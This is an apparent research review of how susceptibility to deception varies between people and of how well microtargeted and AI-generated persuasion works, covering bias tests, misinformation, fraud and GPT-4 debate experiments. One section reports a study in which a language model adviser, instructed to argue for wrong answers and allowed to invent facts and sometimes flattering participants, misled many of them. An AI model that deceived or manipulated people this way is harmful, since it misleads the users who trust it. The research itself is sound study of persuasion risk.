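If some people are easier to mislead than others, a scammer can gain by choosing whom to target, even if every target gets the same letter. Calling someone gullible also implies that they are easy to mislead in different situations, so that a person who believes horoscopes would also pay a fake invoice. Psychologists have tested this idea by giving the same people many different tasks. Most of these tasks measure reasoning errors or belief in false statements, and only a few record what people do when someone tries to deceive them.

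### How to look for a single trait

If people differ in one general susceptibility, those who do badly on one task should tend to do badly on the rest. Researchers therefore start with the correlations between tasks, then use factor analysis to work out whether a few hidden variables, called factors, could have produced them. The simplest model has one general factor. Each task has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor, and two tasks with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If some tasks correlate much more strongly than their loadings imply, the model needs another factor.

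As with tailored messages, a high correlation between people's responses to two exploits suggests that some people are easier to mislead in general. If the correlation is low, that suggests the differences between people come from how well each exploit fits each person, or from chance.

Chance can easily hide a general factor. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from stable differences between people. Researchers estimate it by checking whether questions of the same kind give consistent results, or whether people score about the same when they retake the test. Unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is:

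observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the two tests' reliabilities. Two biases that truly correlate at 0.5 will appear to correlate at only 0.18 if both tests have a reliability of 0.35.

Classic bias experiments are often poor tests of individuals. Psychologists designed them to produce large average effects, but an exploit that affected everyone equally would have zero reliability as a test of susceptibility, because it would show no differences between people. Measuring some biases also requires two answers from each person. To measure one person's framing effect, a researcher has to show them both versions of the question, and people who notice the resemblance may try to answer consistently.

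*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies that measured 41 biases in individuals. Of the 78 studies that asked several questions about the same bias, only 14 reported reliability. Most of the reported values were above the common standard of 0.70, but those for framing ranged from 0.17 to 0.85 and those for sunk cost from 0.03 to 0.76. A weak correlation between framing and another bias may therefore result from unreliable measurement, even if people prone to one are also prone to the other.

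### One bias rarely predicts another

In the late 1990s, Keith Stanovich and Richard West began giving people sets of problems from research on biases. People with higher cognitive ability tended to do better, but not on every bias. For example, ability did not predict myside bias, the tendency to judge claims by whether they suit one's own opinions.

Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues took a similar approach in 2007 with a set of tests of adult decision-making competence. The tests measure, among other things, resistance to framing and sunk costs, overconfidence, and the ability to apply a rule for choosing between products. The 360 participants came from the Pittsburgh area and were aged 18 to 88. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reports reliabilities of 0.54 to 0.77 for the individual tests and correlations of about 0.50 between people's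 first and second scores.

*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* reports that people who scored low on these tests had more often suffered mishaps from a list of 41, such as missing a flight. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence*, which tested people at 19 and again at 30, supports the view that such measures are stable over time. This is only indirect evidence about exploits, because missing a flight is not the same as being deceived.

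In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) looked for a general factor across a wider range of biases. They gave 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian university students, one of two questionnaires with a single question on each of 13 biases. The total scores had reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.23, which imply average correlations between questions of only about 0.04 and 0.02. But a single question is a very unreliable test. If each question had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.2 between biases would appear as 0.04. The result is therefore consistent with a modest general trait, but a short quiz can't measure it. At an average correlation of 0.04, a test would need more than 50 such questions to reach a reliability of 0.70.

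The wording of the questions also strongly affected the results. In a second study, Aczel and colleagues gave 527 people one of three sets of published questions about the same seven biases. Depending on the set, 17, 28 or 82 percent of people answered the question about small samples correctly. The biases also fell into different groups in each set, so a factor found with one wording may not appear with another.

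*Individual differences in cognitive biases* (Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov, 2015) avoided much of the reliability problem by asking several questions about each of seven biases. The tests had reliabilities between 0.66 and 0.94, yet the correlations between biases were below 0.20 in a sample of 243 undergraduates. Correcting for unreliability raises that limit only to about 0.3. If two biases did correlate at 0.3 and scores followed a bell curve, someone in the quarter most resistant to one bias would still have about a 35 percent chance of being in the half more susceptible to the other.

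Other studies find more in common across tests, but the common part may be an ability rather than gullibility. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 people and found a common ability behind some rationality tests but not all. This ability correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence. *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić) found a single weak factor in two studies. Numeracy and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view) accounted for most of that factor. A twin study that Dolan (2025) describes in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* goes further, suggesting that irrational choices may be just another sign of lower intelligence.

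Besides skill with numbers, the habit of checking a first impression seems to affect how easily people are misled. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) compared eight such problems with eight equally difficult ones that had no tempting answer, and the first set had more predictive power. The habit of checking should help against any exploit that depends on a quick reaction, but not much against one that is still convincing after more thought.

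### Visual illusions and suggestion

Visual illusions are a cleaner test because they involve no arithmetic or opinions. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* (Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues, 2026), 30 people adjusted lines, disks and shades of gray until they looked equal in 13 illusions. How strongly one illusion affected a person did not correlate significantly with how strongly any other did. This result alone is weak evidence, since a sample of 30 would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time. But several earlier studies also found weak correlations, and unreliable measurement is not a good explanation for them, because people's scores on each illusion were usually consistent when they repeated it.

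Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023), in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had 250 people make 1,340 quick judgments each, such as which of two lines was longer, while the strength of ten illusions varied. One general factor explained 48 percent of the variance in the scores. Its loadings ranged from 0.83, for an illusion that makes vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones, to 0.19, for one about circles. By the rule given earlier, the two illusions with the highest loadings would correlate at 0.63 and the two with the lowest at 0.07. The scores came from errors people made while answering quickly, so the factor may partly reflect how people trade accuracy for speed.

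Suggestibility, the tendency to respond to what others suggest, does not seem to be a single trait either. In 1945, the psychologists Hans Eysenck and W. D. Furneaux reported that people who swayed when told they were falling were not especially likely to notice a smell that an experimenter had hinted at.

### Nonsense, false news and fraud

Tests of belief in empty or false statements come closer to measuring how easily people are deceived. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound they found sentences that a computer had assembled from impressive words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." People who gave these sentences higher ratings tended to score lower on cognitive reflection and verbal ability, and to believe more in the paranormal. Part of the difference could come from some people giving higher ratings in general, which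 is also a problem with ratings of voices and faces.

Researchers have also asked people directly how gullible they are. In 2020, Alessandra Teunisse and colleagues published a scale with separate parts for being easily persuaded and for missing signs that someone is untrustworthy. Scam victims scored higher on it than members of a skeptics' organization. But victims may rate themselves as gullible because they remember being scammed.

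People can fall for false news because they are bad at telling true headlines from false ones, or because they tend to believe headlines in general. Someone who believes 80 percent of both true and false headlines is no worse at telling them apart than someone who believes 20 percent of both, but is much easier to deceive. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) measured the ability and the tendency separately, using data on more than 11,000 Americans from 31 experiments. Older people and more analytical thinkers were better at telling true from false, and were also more inclined to call headlines false. People were more inclined to call a headline true when it suited their politics or seemed familiar.

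How easily someone is misled depends partly on the source, so the same reader can be skeptical of one newspaper and credulous about another. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes an experiment in which conservatives found misinformation from conservative sources more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse held for liberal sources.

The same trait can also have opposite effects in different countries. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* compared samples from Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2020. Older people believed less of the misinformation in four of the countries but more in Mexico.

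In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Tian Lin and colleagues sent 100 younger and 58 older internet users a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days without telling them about the simulation. Forty-three percent clicked at least once. That would be expected even if everyone were equally susceptible, with a 2.6 percent chance of clicking on each email. But older women clicked the most, and the persuasion techniques that worked best differed between age groups.

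The profile of fraud victims varies with the type of fraud. In a 2011 survey by the AARP Foundation, a charity for older Americans, victims of investment fraud tended to be men with more education and higher incomes, while lottery fraud victims tended to have less of both. An earlier US study found that investment fraud victims knew more about finance than people who had not been defrauded. A person can therefore be fairly safe from fake lotteries but at risk from fake investments. However, these comparisons mix susceptibility with exposure, because people with savings receive more investment offers.

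### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors people made when an adviser directly tried to mislead them, along with several traits that might predict those errors. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether a helium balloon moves forward or backward in an accelerating car, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up.

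In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often the adviser won the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and type of question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
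|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Participants who received feedback became more wary of a bad adviser. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. The 48 percent is striking because these people had been right and, on average, 95 percent confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3 percent would have switched by chance, compared with about 40 percent in the first two experiments, where people were unsure.

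Trust in the AI adviser started high and fell when people learned of its mistakes, but they did not always act on their distrust. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still accepted its final answer 61 percent of the time. They were unsure whether its errors were accidental or it had been instructed to mislead them.

Conversation was a large part of the effect. In Experiment 3, a one-line message stating the adviser's answer persuaded 17 percent of people, while a conversation persuaded 42 percent. In Experiment 4, human advisers with the same task won 65 percent of all conversations and the AI won 83 percent. The AI was more likely to succeed when it flattered the participant, but Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

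Confidence helped people resist the AI more when their initial answer was correct. Among participants who were initially correct, the AI's predicted success fell from 82 percent at 50 percent confidence to 60 percent at 90 percent confidence. Among those initially wrong, it fell only from 83 to 77 percent. But confident people were often wrong on these questions, and 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were incorrect.

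In the first three experiments, participants also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, whose ten parts cover traits such as self-control, willingness to gamble and attitudes to advertising. Within single experiments, the scale predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. When the three were combined, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 3.9 percentage point higher chance of being persuaded. The estimates were similar in size across the experiments, so the inconsistency probably came from too little data.

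Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, accounted for most of this. The chance of being persuaded was 3.9 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing all ten parts of the scale (p = 0.054), but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant. People who think things through may be more willing to examine the fluent, fact-filled arguments that the AI adviser typically produced.

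Participants who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first, but unlike those with a high need for cognition, they were no harder to persuade. Few had advanced training, so this doesn't show that physicists would be just as easy to persuade about physics. The conversations were all about similar factual puzzles, so need for cognition might protect people from this kind of exploit but not from others, such as romance scams.

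### Temporary states

A person's susceptibility can also change from day to day. In *Fake news, fast and slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook had people judge headlines quickly while memorizing a pattern, then again with unlimited time. The second judgment reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. This supports the common advice to distrust anyone who demands an immediate decision.

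Fatigue may have a similar effect. *Need for cognition moderates the impairment of decision making* links night shifts to worse decisions among nurses, and the strength of that link depended on a trait, their need for cognition.

The evidence on loneliness and grief comes mainly from surveys. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues (2013) studied about 4,400 older Americans, 4.5 percent of whom reported being defrauded in the previous five years. The share was 14 percent among those who were most depressed and whose social needs were least satisfied. In a 2011 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, fraud was more common among people who had recently had a serious setback, such as a death in the family, a divorce or a job loss. These surveys can't isolate the effect of grief or loneliness. A widow may be more exposed because she is grieving, because she has just received an inheritance or because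 nobody else now sees her mail.

Lack of knowledge is partly a state too, because it depends on the question. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the same person can be certain about one puzzle and guess at the next. In the conversations without feedback, an always-wrong adviser won 89 percent of the time when people were unsure and 48 percent when they were confident and correct. This gap of 41 percentage points comes from two separate experiments and is partly due to unsure people often switching anyway. Still, it is far larger than the gap of about 8 percentage points between people one standard deviation above and below the average on the persuasion scale.

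### How well anyone can pick out the susceptible

Knowing everyone's score on the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale would help an attacker only a little. Suppose an AI adviser persuades 60 percent of people. At 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation of score, it would persuade about 67 percent of the highest-scoring tenth. Given one person who was persuaded and one who was not, picking the higher scorer would identify the persuaded one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The outcome of a single conversation is partly luck, so the scale might better predict how often a person is persuaded over many conversations.

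Predictions can be more accurate within one topic. In the COVID-19 study, personal characteristics explained between 21 and 36 percent of the variation in belief, depending on the country. If scores follow a bell curve, these characteristics can predict which of two people believes more of the misinformation about 65 to 70 percent of the time. Accuracy would probably be lower for people outside the original samples, and lower still for false claims about another subject.

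Fraud is harder to predict because it is rare. Even in the most vulnerable group that Lichtenberg and colleagues found, six out of seven people had not reported any fraud. A list of such people might triple a scammer's success rate, but most calls would still fail.

Someone recruiting raters for an AI system could not rely on the persuasion scale either. Using it to turn away the more susceptible half of applicants would lower the adviser's success rate only from 60 to about 57 percent. Feedback had a much larger effect in Experiment 3, where the always-wrong adviser succeeded 21 percent of the time when participants received feedback and 48 percent when they did not. But a recruiter can give raters feedback only on questions whose answers are already known.

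## Matching a message to a person's known traits

Persuaders also use data about people to choose or write messages for a particular person or small group, a practice called microtargeting. It became notorious after the 2016 US election, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to aim political messages at voters. Researchers have since measured its effects on clicks, purchases, donations, policy attitudes and how persuasive people rate the messages. Most of the messages were ordinary advertisements or political arguments, so the results are about whether microtargeting persuades people, not whether it leads them into error.

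### From data to delivery

Microtargeting takes four steps, and each loses some accuracy:

1. Collect data, such as survey answers, purchases or the pages a person has liked online. These records are patchy. Some describe another member of the household, or an interest the person has since dropped.
2. Infer a trait from the data, such as party or personality. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm that knows 300 of a user's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. But spouses also make mistakes, and *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes that the quality of such predictions is often hard to assess.
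3. Choose or write a message that suits the trait. The writer has to guess what appeals to people unlike themselves. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that young, highly political campaign workers mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.
4. Deliver the message. A campaign can usually pick an audience, but the platform's software decides who in that audience sees the message, and many of them scroll past it.

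Losses of accuracy at different steps compound. Suppose extraversion (how outgoing someone is) correlates at 0.3 with preferring a lively advertisement to a quiet one, and the persuader's estimate of extraversion correlates at 0.5 with the real trait. The estimate then correlates at only 0.15 with the preference. If the two advertisements are equally popular overall, a persuader who knew everyone's true extraversion could give 60 percent of people the one they prefer. A persuader using the estimate could do so for 55 percent, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin.

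If one message is better overall, weak information about a person adds almost nothing. In the earlier example, where one of two messages worked 2 pp better on average, tailoring with perfect knowledge gained 1.9 pp. By the same formula, tailoring to a trait that correlates at 0.3 with the difference between a person's two responses gains 0.2 pp. At a correlation of 0.15, the gain is about 0.01 pp, because the persuader almost never has enough reason to choose the message that is worse on average.

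### Personality and Facebook advertisements

Sandra Matz and colleagues reported the best-known early success in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). Their three field experiments reached more than 3.5 million people with advertisements written to suit a particular level of extraversion or openness to experience (roughly, curiosity about new things). Advertisements that matched the recipient's level produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

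These are relative gains, and people rarely buy something because of an online advertisement. If 10 viewers in 100,000 buy after one advertisement and 15 after another, the second sells 50 percent more but changes what only 5 people in 100,000 do. A difference that small could still be very valuable to a shop or a scammer.

In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. The platform shows each advertisement to the people it predicts are most likely to respond, so two advertisements aimed at the same audience can reach different people. Suppose one reaches people who click on 3 percent of the advertisements they see, and the other reaches people who click on 2 percent. The first will have a 50 percent higher click rate even if the wording makes no difference.

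Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Part of the pattern supports them, because an advertisement that simply reached keener viewers should do better in every audience, not just the one it was written for. But the software learns from early clicks, so it might find keener viewers for each advertisement in the audience that advertisement suits, which would exaggerate a small effect of matching. An experiment that randomly assigned people to advertisements would avoid the problem.

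Controlled experiments also suggest that matching can work. In 2022, Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motivations, such as their goals and values. Matching made messages more persuasive on average. But a persuader can't use that average to estimate the gain from tailoring without knowing what the matched messages were compared with.

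### The choice of comparison message

In the earlier example with three messages and three groups, giving each group its best message moved people by 7 percentage points on average. The size of the improvement depends on what people would have received instead.

| Comparison message | Average effect | Apparent gain from matching |
|---|---|---|
| Best single message for everyone | 5.0 pp | 2.0 pp |
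| Message picked at random | 4.2 pp | 2.8 pp |
| Message that suits another group | 2.8 pp | 4.2 pp |

Every row has the same people and messages. Only the 2.0 percentage-point difference is the gain from tailoring. If a matched message beats a mismatched one, that shows fit effects exist, but tailoring could still be a waste of effort.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested targeted political advertisements in two stages. In the first, 1,500 people each saw one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, chosen at random. Algorithms then learned to predict opinions of Biden from the advertisement and nine traits, including age, income, party and ideology. In the second stage, the best algorithm picked, for each of another 900 people, the advertisement it predicted would lower that person's opinion of Biden most. These people might have liked Biden less because the advertisements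 suited them, or just because the algorithm had stopped showing weak ones. A comparison with random advertisements mixes these two gains, so the paper separates them.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

In a 2023 paper described by MIT News, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared targeting with the strongest alternative. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements for or against it. The two policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They then used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.

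In the next phase, more than 5,000 people were randomly assigned to see basic information, the advertisement that did best overall, a random advertisement, or the one the model picked for them. The model used one to four of the person's characteristics, such as party, ideology, age and moral values. Because this phase measured the effects again, a lucky result in the first phase could not inflate the measured benefit of matching.

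Targeting by a single characteristic changed attitudes 70 percent more than showing everyone the best advertisement. This gain is surprisingly large, because in the earlier example with 15 advertisements and two audiences, choosing separately for each audience was only 31 percent better than the best common choice, even when the audiences' responses correlated at −0.5. A 70 percent gain would require the groups to disagree strongly about which advertisements were good, or the advertisements to vary more in strength than in the example. Chance may also have raised the estimate.

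The gain appeared mainly for one of the two policies. It was also smaller in a second experiment, in which the campaign could choose which policy to talk about as well as which advertisement to show.

Matching messages to more than one trait added no benefit. One likely reason is that each extra trait leaves less data about each kind of person. Suppose a campaign shows each of 20 advertisements to 500 people, or 10,000 in all. Dividing each advertisement's viewers by one trait with two values leaves 250 per group, and dividing them by four such traits leaves about 31. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a group's average rises from 1.6 to 4.5 points, nearly as much as a typical message moves people. A model can reduce this error by using data from similar groups, but only to the extent that those groups respond alike.

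Rand, one of the paper's authors, points out that businesses can keep improving their targeting because they see who buys, while campaigns rarely learn whose votes they changed. Fraudsters are more like businesses in this respect, because a victim's payment shows them which story worked.

Later evidence from real campaigns is less favorable to targeting than the 70 percent figure. Tappin (2024), in *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, reported on an analysis of hundreds of experiments with advertisements that American campaigns had paid for. The team used the differences between groups in those experiments to simulate what a campaign could gain from targeting, and found that the gain was probably small and, given how campaigns currently operate, perhaps negligible. A review, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), concludes that microtargeted messages rarely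 beat the single most persuasive message for the whole population. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that very narrow targeting was not a uniquely powerful way to persuade people about climate policy either, even though the subject seems promising for tailoring because different groups prefer different policies.

### Messages that readers rate as persuasive

A persuader can use a language model to write a new advertisement for each reader. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tested this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In one study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone enthusiastic and one for someone quiet. The 471 participants indicated which advertisement in each pair was more effective and took a personality test. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion,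 preference for the extraverted advertisement rose by 0.29 standard deviations. The link was weaker for conscientiousness (0.20) and openness (0.16), and absent for agreeableness.

If the two advertisements in a pair were equally popular, choosing between them by a person's extraversion would give about 59 percent of people the one they prefer. The fit effect is therefore real but modest, even when extraversion is measured with a personality test instead of guessed from someone's likes. People also had to choose between two tailored advertisements, so their answers can't show whether a generic one would have done as well. The paper's last study came closer to showing this by comparing advertisements ChatGPT wrote for 297 individuals, whose personalities the researchers already knew, with advertisements from generic prompts. The researchers present the result as further evidence that personalization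 works.

Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found consistent benefits from matching political advertisements to personality across four studies, but their paper, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describes the effects as "rather small". In a simulation based on these results, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match made 2,490 more people in every 100,000 rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a 5-point persuasiveness scale. Replacing the worst match with the best raised the number to 11,405, more than four times as many, only because the comparison was more extreme.

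The simulation counts these people as persuaded, but people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. A lifelong supporter of a policy may admire a message in its favor and hold the same view as before. Ratings are also weak evidence of whether people can protect themselves. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, gave readers pop-up warnings about targeted political advertisements. The advertisements that matched the reader's personality kept their advantage in ratings, but the ratings don't show how much the advertisements would have changed a warned reader's views.

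### Messages that change attitudes

The advantage mostly disappears in experiments that measure attitudes and compare tailored messages with a strong generic one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked people for demographic and political details and passed these to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Each message was tailored to the participant's own traits, tailored to incorrect traits, or untargeted and meant to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support toward its position, compared with a control group.

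| Issue | Reader's own traits | Incorrect traits | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Overall, the difference between correctly targeted and untargeted messages could easily be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.6 percentage points in favor of the untargeted message to 0.9 points in favor of the targeted one. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from this kind of tailoring, but not a small one.

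Both sides of the debate can find support in the NATO results. The untargeted message did 2.8 percentage points better than the message matched to the reader's own traits. But the matched message did 4.7 percentage points better than one written for incorrect traits, so a study with only those two conditions would have reported a clear success for matching.

More detailed profiles didn't measurably help. Each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly better than those based on one.

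Tailoring made the messages seem slightly better aimed. People who read a message written for their own traits were 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read the untargeted message to say that their message would be most compelling to someone "somewhat similar" to them. But the tailored messages did not change attitudes any more than the untargeted one did, so a study that relied on such impressions might have overestimated the value of targeting.

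In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring messages. In two experiments with about 1,850 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration or on how schools should handle political topics. It used a generic message, a microtargeted message, a short conversation in which it argued directly, or a short "motivational interview" in which it asked people to find their own reasons to change. Attitudes generally moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the motivational interview about immigration had no significant effect. Neither microtargeting nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message.

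Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp between strategies. If tailoring adds 12 percent to a message's effect, as in one of the earlier examples, it would raise a 3 pp effect by only about 0.4 pp, which this experiment would probably miss. The null result is still informative because theories that favor customization generally predict larger gains.

The microtargeted and generic messages may have had similar results partly because they differed in presentation but not much in content. When the researchers had an AI model summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries overlapped strongly across strategies. This made the study a clean test of customized wording, but it leaves open whether finding a different argument for each reader would work better.

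Advertising research also suggests that language models are better at general appeal than at tailoring. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had people choose between advertisements by AI and by human experts. People chose the AI's advertisements 51 percent of the time when both kinds were tailored to personality, effectively a tie, and 59 percent of the time when both used general appeals, such as expert authority or a product's popularity. The two experiments used different formats, and neither compared tailored advertisements with generic ones, so the contrast is only suggestive.

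### When the match is wrong

Since every step of microtargeting loses accuracy, some people will get a message meant for someone else. Caffier and colleagues studied this with charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026). They sorted participants into 24 profiles by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showed each person six short posts from different cancer charities. Two posts were generic, two suited the person's profile, and two suited a nearly opposite one. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal suited to a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

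In the first study, with 658 people, correct personalization did not significantly increase donations compared with generic posts, and wrong personalization reduced them. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalized posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly personalized ones. Wrong personalization therefore barely reduced donations in the second study, although wrongly personalized posts still received fewer likes than generic ones.

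In both studies, mismatches lowered the ratings of posts written by the AI model GPT-4.5, but not of posts written by people. The model may have emphasized the reader's supposed identity more, making mistakes more obvious. Ratings did not reliably reflect the benefit of a correct match. In the second study, people rated the AI's generic and correctly personalized posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but correct personalization raised donations overall.

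These results differ from those of Hackenburg and Margetts on how much profiling mistakes matter. Based on the donation figures from the second study, a charity would raise more by tailoring its message even if it got the profile right only one time in twenty. But based on the attitude figures from GPT-4's political messages, the untargeted message would do better than tailoring even if the profile were always right. The accuracy a persuader needs therefore depends heavily on how good the untargeted message is.

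The donation experiments may overstate both effects. Participants saw all six posts together and had a fixed amount to give, so an appeal could draw donations away from the other posts without increasing total giving. An almost opposite profile is also an extreme error, since real targeting would more often get one trait wrong and the others right.

A message can reach its intended group and still fail with some members. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) analyzed advertisements that were aimed at Republicans and had worked on them overall. A model that looked for differences between groups predicted that the advertisements would raise belief in some groups and lower it in others. Party, ethnicity and age were the most useful predictors. The researchers tested the model on data they had not used to train it.

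### Traits as a guide to beliefs

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a reader's demographic profile may have little to do with what makes a political argument convincing. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what various groups think. Even if it was right about a group's average opinion, it may have written for a stereotype. For example, a message for "a religious conservative aged 61" could appeal to tradition even though that reader supports NATO because her grandson is stationed in Poland.

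Stated beliefs avoid part of this problem because they bear directly on the argument. A persuader who knows that someone opposes a bill because of its cost can talk about the cost, without guessing the objection from age or party. Traits remain useful when they strongly predict the relevant belief, as party does for many political issues. That might explain why Tappin and colleagues found a large gain from matching messages to one trait and none from adding more.

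Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that researchers have tested personalization too narrowly. Their paper, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), defines personalization as fitting a message to an individual's preferences and needs, which covers much more than age or party. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny and Matz classify studies by how the persuader gathers information, what kind it is, how the persuader turns it into a message, and how the message reaches the person.

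Most studies have matched messages to only one personality trait, and demographic categories may be too broad. For example, an advertiser might show a commercial for a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan who can't stand dragons and elves. A system that had read the fan's posts or chatbot conversations could avoid this mistake. Teeny and Matz also suggest that messages could combine several traits or be repeated over time, though they warn that people may find too much personalization invasive.

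Kellogg Insight reports that existing research generally finds individualized messages more effective than generic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the political experiments. But those experiments don't refute the broader argument. Tappin and colleagues and Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from combining several traits, but these were mostly demographic and political categories, not detailed records of what a person had said or done. GPT-4 is also far less capable than current models, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower bound on what language models can do.

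The flu-shot experiments give the argument some support, since the gain was larger where researchers had richer records. But rich data doesn't guarantee a large gain, as the experiments with personalized jokes showed. Databases also often lack what people believe about a particular question, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them.

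## Tailoring by AI systems in conversation

An AI system can fit an argument to a person in two ways. It can use a supplied profile, which is information that someone gives it before the conversation starts, such as the person's age, party or opinion on the issue. It can also fit each reply to what the person has just said, which lets it find out objections that a leaflet writer would have to guess. For example, a chatbot might know from a profile that a man is 70 and votes conservative, then learn from his second message that he opposes a new rail line because the noise would frighten his horses.

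An AI without a profile of a person can still tailor its replies to what they say, such as the point about the horses. Experiments that compare conversations with and without a profile therefore measure only what the profile adds, and may find little gain even if tailoring within the conversation works well. Most of these experiments measured changes in attitude, and a few measured choices or donations.

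### Debates with and without a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

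The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no profile.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

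An 81 percent increase in the odds means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time.

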